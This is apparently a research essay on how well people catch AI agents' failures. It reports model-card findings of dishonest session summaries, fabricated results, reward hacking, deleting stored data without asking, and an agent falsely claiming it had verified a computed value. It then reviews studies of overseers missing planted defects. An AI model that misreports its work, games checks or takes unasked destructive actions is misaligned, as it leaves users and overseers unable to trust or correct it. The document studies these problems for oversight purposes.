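In one of Anthropic's tests, the model reads a prepared transcript of a coding session and summarizes it for the user. The transcript contains problems that the user would probably miss, such as failing tests and unimplemented features. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Anthropic's June 2026 card, reports that 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries were dishonest, compared with 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5.

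The drop from 65.2% is too large to dismiss, although it is between models from different lines, Sonnet and Opus, rather than two generations of the same line. Fable 5 is newer and more capable than Opus 4.8 but did slightly worse, which could easily be chance. The test also leaves out an important part of the problem, because it measures only whether a model summarising a finished session reports the failures present in the text. If an agent never counted the rows, its transcript contains no such failure to report.

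Another of Anthropic's tests gives the model defective data and code that handles the defects badly, for instance by recording bad measurements as zero. The model fails if it notices the problem but presents the resulting figures without mentioning it. Claude Opus 4.8 never failed this way and was the first model to get a perfect score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 also includes five examples of the model falling short of human researchers, and labels two of them "Fabrication" and two "Cheap verification skipped". Anthropic selected these examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen, but they do show that a model with a perfect score on one honesty test can still invent results in open-ended research.

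Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate than Opus 4.8 overall, but it made slightly more false factual claims. This can happen if a model attempts more questions and admits ignorance less often, which gives users more right answers but also more wrong ones stated confidently.

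*Section 4a*, a reader's summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates of reward hacking in tests where models operate a computer through its screen. When the prompt discouraged hacking, the rate was 3.8% for Mythos Preview, compared with 31.6% and 20.6% for the earlier Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Ordinary users may not think to include such a warning.

Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025) offers little for comparison. The commentator thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.5* that the card describes various tests without giving the results.

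OpenAI used real conversations to estimate how often its models falsely claim to have completed work. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow this, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new version of the last reply. An automatic system then labelled any misbehaviour. Compared with GPT-5.5 in the same simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented how much work it had completed about 30% less often and concealed uncertainty about 10% less often.

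The 30% drop is less certain than it sounds. OpenAI used a lenient threshold for statistical significance and did not correct for testing many behaviours. When it compared simulated GPT-5.5 conversations with real ones, the simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, slightly more than the reported improvement. Comparing two simulations should cancel some of that error, but probably not all.

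The simulation also covers ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI found a less encouraging trend when it simulated its own staff's use of coding agents, with another model imitating the tools. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI usually rates exaggerated claims of success as less severe than such actions, so the increase doesn't show whether false reports also became more common.

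Agents still made false claims about work they had finished. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation. When somebody challenged this, the model found that the script had assigned the value it was supposed to calculate. OpenAI says such behaviour remains rare in absolute terms, but advises users to supervise the model's coding work, particularly in long runs.

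## Why some failures are harder to notice

Studies of transcripts and final reports show what agents do wrong, but not how often a person would notice. One can partly predict this from the evidence each kind of failure leaves behind and what it takes to check for it. Experiments with human overseers can then test the prediction.

### Four questions about each failure

Whether an overseer notices a failure depends on at least four things:

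- whether the failure leaves a mark in the transcript;
- whether somebody without expert knowledge of the task can recognise the mark;
- whether the final message gives its reader a reason to look;
- how much it costs to get diagnostic evidence.

The answers in the table are judgements based on the runs described so far, not measurements.

| Failure | Mark in the transcript | Can a non-expert recognise it? | Reason to look in the final message? | Cost of diagnostic evidence |
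|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed actions | The same action and error, many times | Usually | Usually, because there is no answer | Almost none, since a program can count repeats |
| Early abandonment | A short run with obvious options untried | Partly, but the excuse may sound reasonable | Yes, if the agent admits that it stopped | Low: try the step again |
| Unverified answer | No check before the answer | Only with some idea of what check to expect | No | Low if a quick check exists, otherwise close to redoing the task |
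| Reasoning error | A wrong step, often written out | Often not | No | Moderate: redo the step or try a case with a known answer |
| Fabricated report | A claim with no matching action | Yes, by comparing the claim with the actions | No, and the claim is reassuring | Low for a specific claim in a short run, higher in a long one |
| Information never looked for | Nothing at any particular place | Rarely, because the reader has to know that the information exists | No | High: somebody has to search independently |

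The failure in the last row is probably the hardest to notice, because the reader may not know what to look for, as they would if they were wondering whether the agent checked its answer. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a medical task in which an agent must decide from a patient's record whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. One of the things the agent has to find out is whether the patient was already on long-term dialysis. If it never looked, the transcript would contain no error message or false statement, so only a reader who knew that dialysis mattered would notice the omission.

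Most failures leave evidence, but someone usually has to interpret it. In the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, 71 of the original faults were in the agents' goals, plans or information about the task. Only 10 were in the interface to their tools, where a malformed command would often produce an error message.

Which row a failure belongs in depends on the reader and on the checks available. An accountant might see at once that a script skips payments, even if the club's treasurer doesn't. A quick check can also make a silent failure easy to find, but only if the overseer thinks to run it. One web search would have exposed GPT-4o's mistake about the tallest building in 1972.

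### Fewer failures, more missed failures

If stronger agents produce more of the failures in the lower rows, overseers will catch a smaller share of failures overall. The number they miss depends on how quickly the catch rate falls compared with the failure rate.

Let *f* be the share of runs that fail and *c* the catch rate. The overseer misses 100 × *f* × (1 − *c*) failures per 100 runs. If she rejects every failure she catches and no correct results, she accepts a share 1 − *fc* of all runs, and the share of accepted runs that are wrong is *f*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *fc*).

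| Invented example | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (*f*) | 50% | 10% |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 90% | 40% |
| Failures missed per 100 runs | 5 | 6 |
| Results accepted per 100 runs | 55 | 96 |
| Wrong share of accepted results | 9.1% | 6.25% |

The stronger agent fails a fifth as often, yet on the same amount of work the overseer misses more failures in total. But each result she accepts from it is more likely to be right. The number of missed failures matters more to someone who has to deal with the consequences of every error, while the chance that an accepted result is right matters more to someone who relies on a single result. The overseer may well also give the stronger agent five times as much work, in which case she will miss 30 failures where she used to miss 5.

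In the example, the overseer misses more failures with the stronger agent only if her catch rate drops very far, to below half. The share of accepted results that are wrong would be higher than with the weaker agent only if she caught fewer than one in ten failures. Even if she caught none, that share would be 10%, because it can't exceed the agent's failure rate. False alarms change these figures slightly. If she also rejected one in ten correct results, the share would be 10% with the weaker agent and 6.9% with the stronger one.

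An overseer's catch rate can fall even if she is as careful as before. Suppose she catches every visible failure and one in five silent ones. If one agent fails in 50 of every 100 runs and an eighth of its failures are silent, she catches 90% of its failures. If another agent fails in 10 of every 100 runs and three quarters of its failures are silent, she catches 40%. The first agent produces 6.25 silent failures per 100 runs and the second produces 7.5, so she misses 5 and 6 respectively. As long as she catches the same share of each kind of failure, she misses more per run only if silent failures become more common per run.

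In the earlier comparisons, wrong answers were rarer among the strongest models in the security investigations but not on the office tasks.

### When checking stops paying

An overseer may also reasonably decide to check less. A review is worth doing if *fc* times the loss avoided per caught failure exceeds the cost of the review.

Suppose a review takes £5 of the treasurer's time, and catching a wrong total saves her £100 after the cost of correcting it. With the weaker agent, a review saves £45 on average (0.5 × 0.9 × £100), so she should do it. With the stronger agent, it saves only £4 on average, so she is better off skipping it. If she does, she will let through ten of the stronger agent's wrong totals in every 100, instead of the six she would miss if she reviewed them.

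If she could still catch 90% of the stronger agent's failures, the review would save £9 and be worth doing. A cheaper check may be worth doing even when a full review isn't. If counting the rows costs 50p and catches 30% of the failures, it saves £3. Higher stakes make a review more worthwhile, just as a higher failure rate does, so it may be worth reviewing the same agent's work on the club's tax return but not on a draft newsletter.

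Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users, who described making roughly this trade-off. They checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, or when the AI had done well before. One user checked the AI's work at first but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job.

Some of them, though, had started checking less without deciding to, and realised it only afterwards. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Silent failures rarely come with such a warning. An overseer who counts only the failures she catches will think the stronger agent fails in 4% of runs, when the true rate is 10%. She may be right that her usual review is not worth £5, but she will trust the accepted results too much and see little reason to look for a better check.

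### Watching a system that usually works

The arithmetic so far depends on the overseer paying the same attention whatever the agent does, and research on older kinds of automation gives reasons to doubt this. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant can make the operator's remaining work harder. Citing studies of vigilance, she wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Watching for unlikely faults is therefore a job for an automatic alarm, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm stops working.

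Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Some of the interviewed users found that approving an agent's commands can become just as mechanical.

Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't repeat the computer's work quickly enough to verify it, so he can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". With agents, checking is sometimes possible. The treasurer can count the rows in a sum without being better at programming than the agent. When the work offers no such shortcut, the person overseeing the agent has much the same problem as the operator.

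She also observed that an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault, so that the readings look normal until the fault is beyond control. She concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". By that standard, a script that stops with an error when it reaches "£30" is better than one that silently skips the entry and prints a total.

Operators also lose skills they no longer use, so the most successful systems may require the most operator training. One interviewed user felt their coding skills were getting rusty because AI now wrote all the code. However, Bainbridge reasoned mostly from other people's studies of industrial plants and aircraft, and did not measure how much any of these problems reduced detection.

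Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for reduced monitoring of a reliable system. A related problem, automation bias, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for other evidence. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. But when monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected problems very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* likewise concludes that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

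A reliable agent therefore doesn't automatically make its overseer complacent. But people often use agents so that they can do something else. Several users in the interviews did other things while the agent worked, and one watched YouTube.

### Rare targets

People also miss more targets in visual search when the targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

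Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, who did not know which cases were part of the study. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 test cases, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session.

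The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers they missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and the other eight were each found by at least one. False alarms were slightly less common in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27%, but that difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than rarity. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on them. In the clinic, only one radiologist read each case. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, which would have reduced misses there, but they could not separate the effect of rarity from the effects of the other differences.

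*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked the data needed for the analysis.

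Wandering attention may also make rare failures harder to notice. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, though its task may have been too easy.

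There are several reasons to doubt that these results transfer to people overseeing agents:

- Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of trials. Many agents still fail far more often than that on difficult tasks.
- The shift was larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Overseers seldom find out that they have accepted a silent failure, so they may shift less.
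- An overseer can often run a test. If 46 rows went into a sum that should have 48, it hardly matters how much evidence she normally needs before suspecting a mistake.

People overseeing agents often don't know what kind of mistake to expect, which makes their task harder than a search experiment, where people know what the target looks like.

Even if the laboratory miss rates applied exactly, the effect would not by itself make people miss more failures. The table shows what the two formulas give for Wolfe's figures, assuming no false alarms.

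| Share of cases with a failure | Share of failures missed | Failures missed per 100 cases | Wrong share of accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 3.5 | 6.5% |
| 10% | 16% | 1.6 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3 | 0.3% |

The share of failures that people miss more than quadruples, but failures become fifty times rarer, so the number missed still falls by more than 90%. That number could rise only if the remaining failures also became much harder to recognise, or if people stopped checking.

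### How much review a reliability target takes

An organisation that can tell which results are most likely to be wrong can save effort by reviewing only those. READY, a method from the AI data company Scale AI, measures how much human review an agent needs to reach a chosen reliability. Chatrath and colleagues tried it on 16 agent systems and 750 questions about patients' records, including the question about kidney injury.

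Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence as a percentage. Cases with confidence below a threshold would go to a human reviewer, and the organisation would accept the other verdicts unread. The reliability of this arrangement is (1 − *r*)*a* + *rh*, where *r* is the share of cases reviewed, *a* is the accuracy of the verdicts accepted unread, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end with the right verdict.

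Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold using half the cases, aiming five percentage points above the target, and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability also reached the target. At a target of 76%, 15 of the 16 systems qualified, although none was that accurate on its own in the first half. The "accuracy alone" column comes from the first half and the other figures from the second.

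| System | Accuracy alone | Share of cases reviewed | Lowest review success at which it qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | Did not qualify |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence was a poorer guide to which verdicts were wrong. Based on the published figures, about 84% of the Sonnet 5 verdicts accepted without review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

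Comparing agents at a single target can mislead, because some agents use only a few confidence values and so allow only a few review thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five values, and it met the target only if every case was reviewed. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and had a more informative confidence score, but it needed review in 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3. This was because Qwen's closest available threshold sent far more cases to review than the target required.

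The confidence stated in a final message can alert the reader to a possible error, but here it did so only moderately well. When one right and one wrong verdict were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the system, with ties counted as half and 50% expected by chance. On these questions, confidence was neither clearly better nor clearly worse at distinguishing right from wrong verdicts for more accurate systems (the correlation was −0.12).

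The amount of review needed also depends on how often reviewed cases end with the right verdict, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed to be 90% but did not measure. Under that assumption, no arrangement could exceed 90% reliability, and every system needed review in more than 90% of cases to reach a target of 85%.

That assumption requires reviewers to catch most of the wrong verdicts. If Sonnet 5 was about as accurate in the second half of the cases as in the first, a little under half of its verdicts sent for review were already right. To reach 90%, reviewers would have to correct about four in five of the wrong ones without changing any right ones to wrong. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if they corrected only about two in five, but GPT-5.6 Luna would not qualify if review success dropped from 90% to 88%.

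## Experiments in which people check finished work

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end with the right verdict. Researchers can measure such a rate by planting a mistake in an AI's work and seeing whether the reviewer corrects it. When Dissanayake and colleagues did this with a coding agent, participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

### Silent and visible defects

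The 36 participants ranged from beginners in Python to advanced programmers. Each did six short tasks, such as totalling members' charges or putting a waiting list in order. For each task, they read the requirements and asked the agent to write a single function, which it inserted directly into the file. They could then read or edit the code, run it on any input, question the agent, and run a set of hidden checks.

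The agent's first version was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a silent defect that the checks missed, and in the remaining two it had a visible defect that the checks caught. Participants could not move on until the checks passed. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality, so code could pass without meeting every requirement.

| Task | Silent defect | Visible defect | Silent defects resolved |
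|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes that run back to back | Returns nothing | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| List who attended each class | Lists people only in the first class they attended | Returns an empty list | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading in the log, not the latest one | Gives every machine an empty status | 4 of 12 (33%) |
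| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | Returns nothing | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | Leaves all the duplicates in | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | Returns an empty result | 9 of 12 (75%) |

Dissanayake and colleagues write that participants "readily identified" the visible failures, but they don't report what share of them participants resolved. That figure would mean little, because nobody could finish a task while the checks were failing.

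The visible defects were also much cruder than the silent ones. Anybody who ran the billing code on an example would have noticed the empty result, even without a failed check. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the mistake being easier to notice.

### The billing task

The billing function had to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored both refunds and cancelled charges. The table uses invented amounts to show what three tests would reveal.

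| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| £40 approved | £40 | £40 |
| £40 approved, £25 cancelled | £40 | £40 |
| £40 approved, £40 refunded | £0 | £40 |

The first two tests each give the same result with or without the defect, although the second is better thought out because it checks one of the requirements. Only the third can reveal the defect. A smaller refund would also expose it, but an equal one makes it easiest to see because the member should then owe nothing. A participant could also find the mistake by reading the code.

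Finding the defect in the task that merges classes takes a more unusual test. The code has one "less than or equal to" that should be "less than", and the error appears only if one class starts exactly when another ends. One of 12 participants resolved it. The researchers had not noticed such large differences between tasks in their pilot. With other defects, the overall figure of 39% could easily have been much higher or lower.

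### Where the defects got through

Participants did some checking beyond the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 silent-defect cases. In 40 cases they examined a risk connected to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those this produced evidence of the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and resolved it in 26. They resolved two more defects by other routes, at least one by reading and editing the code.

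The other 43 defects got through at different points:

| What the participant did | Unresolved cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not resolve it | 4 |

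In more than half of the unresolved cases, the participant did extra checking that was too general to test any particular requirement. Cases rarely went unresolved because the participant was inactive. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, or to write tests that the participants then ran. Running the agent's tests can work if the person understands what they cover. One participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, tried an input that did, and found the defect.

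People noticed 32 of the 71 defects, so the catch rate was 45%, slightly higher than the resolution rate.

Participants did better in the second half of the session. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They did extra checking about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91%). They found revealing evidence in 15 cases in the first round and recognised the defect in 11 of them, compared with 20 and 19 in the second. The increases in recognition and resolution were statistically significant, but the increase in revealing evidence was not.

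Between the rounds, participants saw whether their first three solutions were right. One participant had expected all three to be right, learned that one had failed, and suspected "a trap in the questions" from then on. The feedback probably helped, but practice may have helped too, and there was no comparison group that received no feedback.

### Confidence, skill and time

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained unresolved (79%), they gave a rating of 4 or 5. When participants had resolved the defect, their ratings were higher by an average of 0.18 points in the first round and 0.28 in the second. These differences are much too small to identify which solutions were wrong. Learning their first-round results barely lowered participants' confidence.

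Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked, and these ratings were more informative. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. The ratings were useful for comparing one person's tasks but not for comparing people, because some people gave themselves high ratings throughout. But participants gave these ratings after finishing, and someone who has just found a defect will naturally feel that they checked thoroughly.

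Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. But those who caught it also needed time to fix it, so the difference doesn't show that longer checking would have caught more defects. Participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they resolved the defect, compared with 43% when they didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the two outcomes.

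Participants who rated themselves as more skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### After a visible failure

Overall, a visible failure did not seem to make participants in this study check later work more carefully. They resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it.

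The timing seemed to matter more. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may be enough to restore trust, but they call the evidence suggestive because the 11 cases came from only six people.

If people's extra caution had simply faded, they should have returned to the 39% they achieved before the visible failure, but they dropped to 9%. The six people may also have been less skilled or just unlucky, although the difference remained after adjusting for the difficulty of each task.

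The published counts are also inconsistent. The two groups add up to 13 resolved defects, but the reported 40% of 35 is 14. If the missing defect belongs to the smaller group, that group resolved 2 of 11, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.14, which is weak evidence of a difference.

### How far the results carry

These were short tasks with planted defects, and little was at stake. One participant said they would have checked more if the work had mattered, so people doing real work may be more careful. But a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and after the first round participants had good reason to suspect one. Someone overseeing a more reliable agent would have less reason to check.

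The defects were also unusual in that each broke a written requirement and had a clear right answer. Mistakes in real work may do neither, but they can look just as convincing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) collected incidents in which AI systems failed their users. In 114 of the 152 incidents with less autonomous systems, the error was in a finished output that looked correct. In one, an Australian government department paid the consultancy Deloitte A$440,000 for a report that contained invented academic references. The collection can't be used to estimate how often people catch such errors, because errors caught in time rarely become incidents.

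### Judging generated assertions

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well programmers judge assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Some researchers hope that people could review a few assertions about what a program should do instead of reading the whole program. This would work only if people can tell when an assertion is wrong.

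In an online survey, 86 Python programmers each judged up to ten assertions written by language models. For each assertion, they saw a function, which they could assume was correct, and judged whether the assertion described its behaviour correctly. The survey used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion.

One function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The incorrect assertion compares the function's answer with its own list of shared numbers but doesn't remove duplicates from that list, so it gets [1, 1] and reports an error even though the function is right. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion identified it as incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. As in the billing task, the right test shows whether the assertion is correct, but the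 person checking has to think of trying a list that contains the same number twice.

Across all functions, participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. They rejected about half of the incorrect assertions and a quarter of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart, but not well. The study balanced correct and incorrect assertions, so rarity doesn't explain why participants missed so many incorrect ones. The pattern was reversed for a function about matching parentheses, where 82% of participants correctly judged the incorrect assertion and only 18% correctly judged the correct one.

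Participants' confidence again didn't indicate whether they were right, averaging about 4 out of 5 for both right and wrong judgements, and for both correct and incorrect assertions. They took an average of 123 seconds to reject an incorrect assertion, compared with 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. The extra time can't have gone into repairs here, because participants only had to judge the assertions. But some of it may have gone into confirming a suspicion. In a follow-up study, ten other programmers thought aloud while judging assertions, and they often worked through a counterexample after they already believed an assertion was wrong.

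Programming experience did not predict accuracy, unlike in the study with the coding agent. The results may differ because writing and running tests was central to that study, and skilled programmers are better at it. That study also had few beginners and advanced programmers, so the link it found could be weaker than it looked.

Written explanations did not help, although Kaufman and colleagues had expected them to. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion tested made people less accurate than complete explanations did, and more confident than no explanation did. An agent that explains its work may therefore make an overseer feel better informed without helping her find its mistakes.

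The models that wrote the assertions, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, are several generations old. Newer models would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would find the remaining ones easier or harder to catch.

### The effort of checking

Careful checking takes effort, and overseers may not be able to keep it up all day. *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of a conference paper by Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which 60 people worked on three Python tasks. The experiment compared working without AI to three ways of getting help from the same language model. With AI, people worked faster, got more correct results and reported a lower workload.

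The researchers also calculated a "verification load" from signs such as failed runs, pauses, rewritten code and switching. This load accounted statistically for part of the increase in stress and fatigue from one task to the next. That is consistent with checking being tiring, but harder tasks or less familiar material could also increase both pauses and stress. Tired people may well catch fewer mistakes, but measuring their fatigue does not show how many they catch.

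That index counts pauses as part of the load, while the participants who resolved silent defects in the coding study spent more time without typing. Both findings make sense if good checking is also tiring, so an organisation that tried to reduce pauses to make work easier might make checking worse.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) measured a higher workload when people used AI to help them read code. This was true for all sizes of code and all levels of experience, and some of the extra load remained after the researchers removed the AI. The paper proposes that the workload rises because people have to understand the code and also compare the AI's account with their own understanding. In the experiment described by CHI 2026 map, AI lowered the workload, but participants had to complete programming tasks, where the AI could take over much of the work.

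Generated tests can reduce the effort of judging code. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), participants reported a lower mental load with an assistant that proposed tests as well as code, possibly because they had fewer suggestions to evaluate. But making the work feel easier doesn't necessarily help people check it better. In the coding study, participants missed the silent defects partly because they had a set of passing tests.

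### Errors outside programming

Experts in other fields miss many planted errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that were deliberately wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the right ones. The 10% matters because someone who rejected every rating would catch every error. Experts caught larger errors more often, rejecting 29% of ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

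People also miss errors in work by other people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 522 peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors, or 29%. So if people catch few of an AI's mistakes, that doesn't show that they trust AI too much. To show that, researchers would have to give people the same flawed work and vary whether it seemed to come from a person or an AI.

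Evidence on errors that nobody planted is scarcer. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three real experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents that helped with analysis and steering. These figures can't be compared directly with the 39% and 49% in the programming studies, because the agents also caught errors, sometimes perhaps before the person could. The person often found problems that took scientific judgement to spot, particularly by looking at plots, while the agents more often found problems in code and logs.

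Medicine provides the most encouraging results. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That reduction of nearly nine tenths is close to the success rate Chatrath and colleagues assumed for review. Clinicians who review notes of their own appointments can compare the text with what they remember, whereas the programmers had to create their own evidence. Omissions may still be especially hard to spot, according to the review.

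Knowledge may also help people catch fabricated reports. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an AI draft that reported a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who turned the draft into a final note removed the claim, and the least experienced left it in. This was the only fabrication in the 50 drafts the researchers audited, so it can't establish how often physicians catch fabrications.

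### What might raise the catch rate

In the coding study, most missed defects got through because the participant never tested the right requirement. Prompts that make people think about what could be wrong might help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested such prompts with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

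The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and they did not increase mental effort. Combining both kinds of question seemed no better and possibly worse. Participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, so asking overseers which aid they like may lead an organisation to choose the wrong one.

For the billing task, a question about assumptions might be "How does this code treat refunds?", which would lead directly to the test that exposes the defect. But an agent that has misunderstood refunds may not think of that question. A method that works for writing plans also may not work for code.

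Showing an AI's method step by step can help people notice obvious mistakes. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users checked an AI's data analyses. One task was to find the best price within a range, but the AI had evaluated only a single price. Eight of nine participants noticed this when the answer listed the steps, compared with five of ten in a preliminary study without them. When the answer also listed technical alternatives, only four of nine noticed. The groups were so small that chance could explain these differences, and listing the steps did not substantially help participants notice the other flaws.

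*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) lists other designs, including warnings and an interface that prompts people to verify and audit the output. It notes that these designs often improved measures such as error detection. Brief training seems less promising, since short courses improved the peer reviewers' results only modestly.

Feedback may help more, if it explains much of the gain between the two rounds of the coding study. An organisation could give overseers similar feedback by occasionally planting a known defect in the work they check and telling them afterwards whether they caught it. It could also use the results to estimate how often they catch defects, which it can't judge from their confidence. But the planted defects would have to resemble the agent's real ones, and those that nobody has caught are the hardest to imitate.

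## Trace displays and automated readers

Most of the programmers who missed a silent defect had the faulty code on their screens. A better display might have helped them find the right line, and a language model might have read the code for them. Researchers have tried both approaches on agents' transcripts.

### Working through a trace display

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. Magentic-UI lists the agent's plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions, next to a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots. Users can edit the plan, take over the browser, and approve or refuse actions that can't be undone.

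In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The researchers checked what each person and agent had produced together, leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Wrong results | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 | Only one case |
| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the relevant recipes |
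| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's price that it could not find |

The participant with the wrong pizza order had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed this, but the cart held only two. The participant would have seen the mistake by checking the cart in the interface's live view of the browser.

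The aquarium task shows that noticing an error may not be enough to correct it. The agent estimated the child's price in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

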